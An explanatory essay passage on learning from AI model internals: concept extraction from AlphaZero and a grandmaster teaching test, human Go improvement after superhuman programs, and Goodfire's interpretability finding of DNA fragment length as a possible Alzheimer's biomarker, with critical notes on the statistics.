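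To find these directions, they used the moves that AlphaZero considered and rejected. If it prefers one continuation because of some idea, that idea should be more strongly present there than in the continuations it judged worse. The researchers therefore looked for a *v* such that

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every step,

where *z*⁺ stands for the activations along the chosen continuation and *z*⁻ for those along a rejected one. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. Many directions can meet these conditions, so a program looks for one whose numbers have the smallest total, ignoring minus signs. This tends to leave most of the numbers at zero.

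Suppose a layer has three neurons. Their activations are 0.1, 1.2 and 0.6 in the chosen continuation, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.7 in the rejected one. The second neuron is enough to tell the two apart, so the direction could be (0, 1, 0), which gives the chosen continuation a score of 1.2 and the rejected one a score of 0.2. The two layers that Schut and colleagues used have 16,384 neurons each.

The researchers wanted ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training, so they started from positions where two versions of it disagreed about the best move. One version was 75 rating points stronger and should therefore score about 61 per cent of the points in a match against the other.

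Many of the candidate directions represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them by testing whether each concept could be taught. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely picked the finished program's move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions, tested it on others, and compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

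To test for novelty, they tried to rebuild each remaining direction from the main patterns of activation that human games produce in the network, and then from those produced by AlphaZero's own games. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's patterns consistently gave the closer match. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining directions, so fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates passed both filters.

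There is some separate evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something that grandmasters' games lack. In one of the two layers, AlphaZero's games produced activations that varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for grandmasters' games. The board positions were about equally varied, so AlphaZero wasn't just reaching more kinds of position. But the comparison only covers what was played, and players may know an idea but avoid it because it is too hard to calculate with the clock running.

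### A bishop that takes a detour

For each concept, Schut and colleagues collected positions that illustrate it and used them as puzzles. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square that helps control the centre. AlphaZero moved it further up the board to g5. Black can drive it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3.

The bishop is now where the grandmaster wanted it, and each side has made one extra move. But Black's pawn is now on h6, which leaves Black's king less safe. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, which players usually value at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six points together. White has the better position after this exchange, but would be lost if the pawn were still on its starting square.

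Players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens. The grandmaster was surprised to see the two used together here, for a long-term advantage instead of a quick win. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice near White's own king.

It is hard to see what these positions have in common. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept uses tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to reach longer-term goals, but warn that their description may be incomplete. They also compared the concept's direction with those of known concepts and found a link to gaining space on the board. A chess coach would probably find this too vague to teach from, so the grandmasters had to learn from the examples.

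### The test with four grandmasters

The four grandmasters who took part all held, or had held, a world championship title. Each first tried to solve 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move.

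| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved, and together they went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to solving nearly half. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12, a measure of how much chance could have moved the average, but this seems too low. With eight gains, three ties and two losses that add up to 11 extra puzzles, the usual calculation across concepts gives at least 0.32. The gain still looks larger than chance alone would usually produce, but by much less than the published figure implies.

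The cause of the gain is also unclear. The study had no control group, so the players might have improved just by practising on a dozen hard puzzles. Or they might have noticed that AlphaZero tends to play strange, quiet moves and started looking for those, without learning any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this second possibility, but think players at this level are less susceptible to it because they routinely look for unusual moves. They call the study a proof of concept.

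The experiment with student networks did have a comparison group. Students trained on a concept's positions improved more than students trained on random positions, which suggests that the concepts contain something useful. But the concept-trained students also got better at unrelated positions, so some of their learning was general. A similar test with people would need a second group of grandmasters, who would see AlphaZero's answers to equally difficult puzzles that don't share a concept. Without that group, we can't tell how much the concepts added beyond ordinary practice with a very strong program.

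### What Go players learned from a black box

The grandmasters saw only AlphaZero's moves, not its neurons or directions. People have always learned from stronger players by studying their moves, and the history of Go shows that they can improve a lot this way.

In March 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared professional play before and after that match, using 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021. The study used KataGo, a superhuman program, to estimate how much each move lowered the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. If KataGo's move gives a 55 per cent chance and the player's gives 52, the player's move scores 97 out of 100.

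Move quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply. Players also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier. Before superhuman programs existed, the first move to depart from a known sequence was about 0.6 points worse than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap almost disappeared, although other moves had improved as well.

Copying the program may explain part of the players' improvement, but it can't explain all of it. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often human moves match a program's, and suggests that people copy its solutions and pass them on. But Shin and colleagues found that moves also improved among the 60 per cent that didn't match KataGo's choice. Play also improved after move 20, by which point 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence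 nobody had played before, so players couldn't have memorised the answers.

According to *Computers and chess masters*, Go players serving in the Korean army, who couldn't use the new programs, didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did. This natural experiment makes it less likely that better training or stronger competition alone raised standards after 2016. The same article cites research finding that professional play started to improve only after a free program came out in early 2017, with younger players gaining the most. This suggests that it helped players to be able to analyze any position with a program, which they couldn't do with only a record of AlphaGo's games.

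None of this required anyone to explain how the programs worked inside. This weakens the grandmaster study as evidence against the worth claim, because the players might have learned as much from AlphaZero's moves in positions chosen some other way. The work on AlphaZero's internals added a way to choose the lessons, by picking out of a huge number of positions the groups that seemed to depend on the same idea. No one has yet tested whether this teaches people faster than ordinary study with a chess program.

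However, the Go results count against a strong version of the complexity claim. People were able to learn part of what makes these programs superhuman and apply it in new positions.

### A clue about Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that people could learn new principles of biology by examining the internals of models trained on biological data. One of its examples is Evo 2, a model of DNA whose activations reveal where a species belongs on the tree of life. This shows that the method can recover real biology, though in this case biologists already knew it.

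Goodfire's January 2026 study, *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, examined Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model from the company Prima Mente. Pleiades reads the fragments of DNA that circulate in blood, including their methylation, chemical marks that affect which genes are active. Prima Mente had used it to build a classifier for Alzheimer's disease from the blood of 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

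Goodfire used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into features and found that nine of them accounted for most of the classifier's success. All nine correlated strongly with the length of the DNA fragments. The researchers hadn't expected this, because earlier work on Alzheimer's had focused on methylation.

They then tested the idea without the autoencoder. From 2,478 measurements of fragment length in different parts of the genome, they selected the 11 that most reliably separated patients from healthy people among the original 81 people, and combined them in a logistic regression. A laboratory can measure these lengths, so anyone checking the result doesn't have to trust the autoencoder.

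The check used 25 people from a separate study. The table gives the probability that the formula ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Measurements used | Result | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

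Fragment length did better than guessing on people the formula had never seen, which is a real test, but 25 people is a very small sample. The intervals for fragment length and methylation overlap too much to tell which is better. The formula that combined all three kinds of measurement did no better than chance on Parkinson's disease, which suggests that it wasn't just detecting general damage to the brain.

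The check was also less independent than it could have been. The patients were new, but Goodfire ran the test itself, and its website lists Prima Mente as a customer. Goodfire says that tests on larger groups are under way. It also points out that fragment length could be related to how the researchers collected the data rather than to the disease. Explaining the model identified fragment length as something to investigate, and laboratory work will have to establish whether it is related to the disease.

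### Partial explanations and full ones

If the result holds up, the explanation of Pleiades will be useful even though it covers very little of the model. It identifies which property of the blood samples the classifier relies on, but not how 7 billion weights turn DNA into a prediction. Similarly, a grandmaster who has learned to provoke the pawn on h6 can use the idea without knowing how AlphaZero judges a position.

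Nobody has anything close to a full explanation of AlphaZero, which would let someone work out what it will play in an unfamiliar position, and why, without running it. Schut and colleagues looked only for concepts that form a single direction and use few neurons, and they assumed that one concept lies behind each plan, though a plan may well combine several. Even after their training, the best players in the world disagreed with AlphaZero on more than half of the puzzles.

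People can fully describe the exhaustive search programs that play some chess endings perfectly, but often they have found no idea in them that a player could use. They have no full description of AlphaZero, yet they have taken a few ideas from it that may be useful. The worth claim doesn't account for AlphaZero, because it depends on the assumption that people must explain a whole system before they can learn anything valuable from it.

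The value of a partial explanation depends on what someone needs it for. A chess player can ignore the 97.6 per cent of candidate concepts that failed the teachability test and study the rest, but an engineer checking a model for dangerous behaviour can't be so selective. Even Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so has reason to be hopeful, accepts that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour people will eventually be able to explain.
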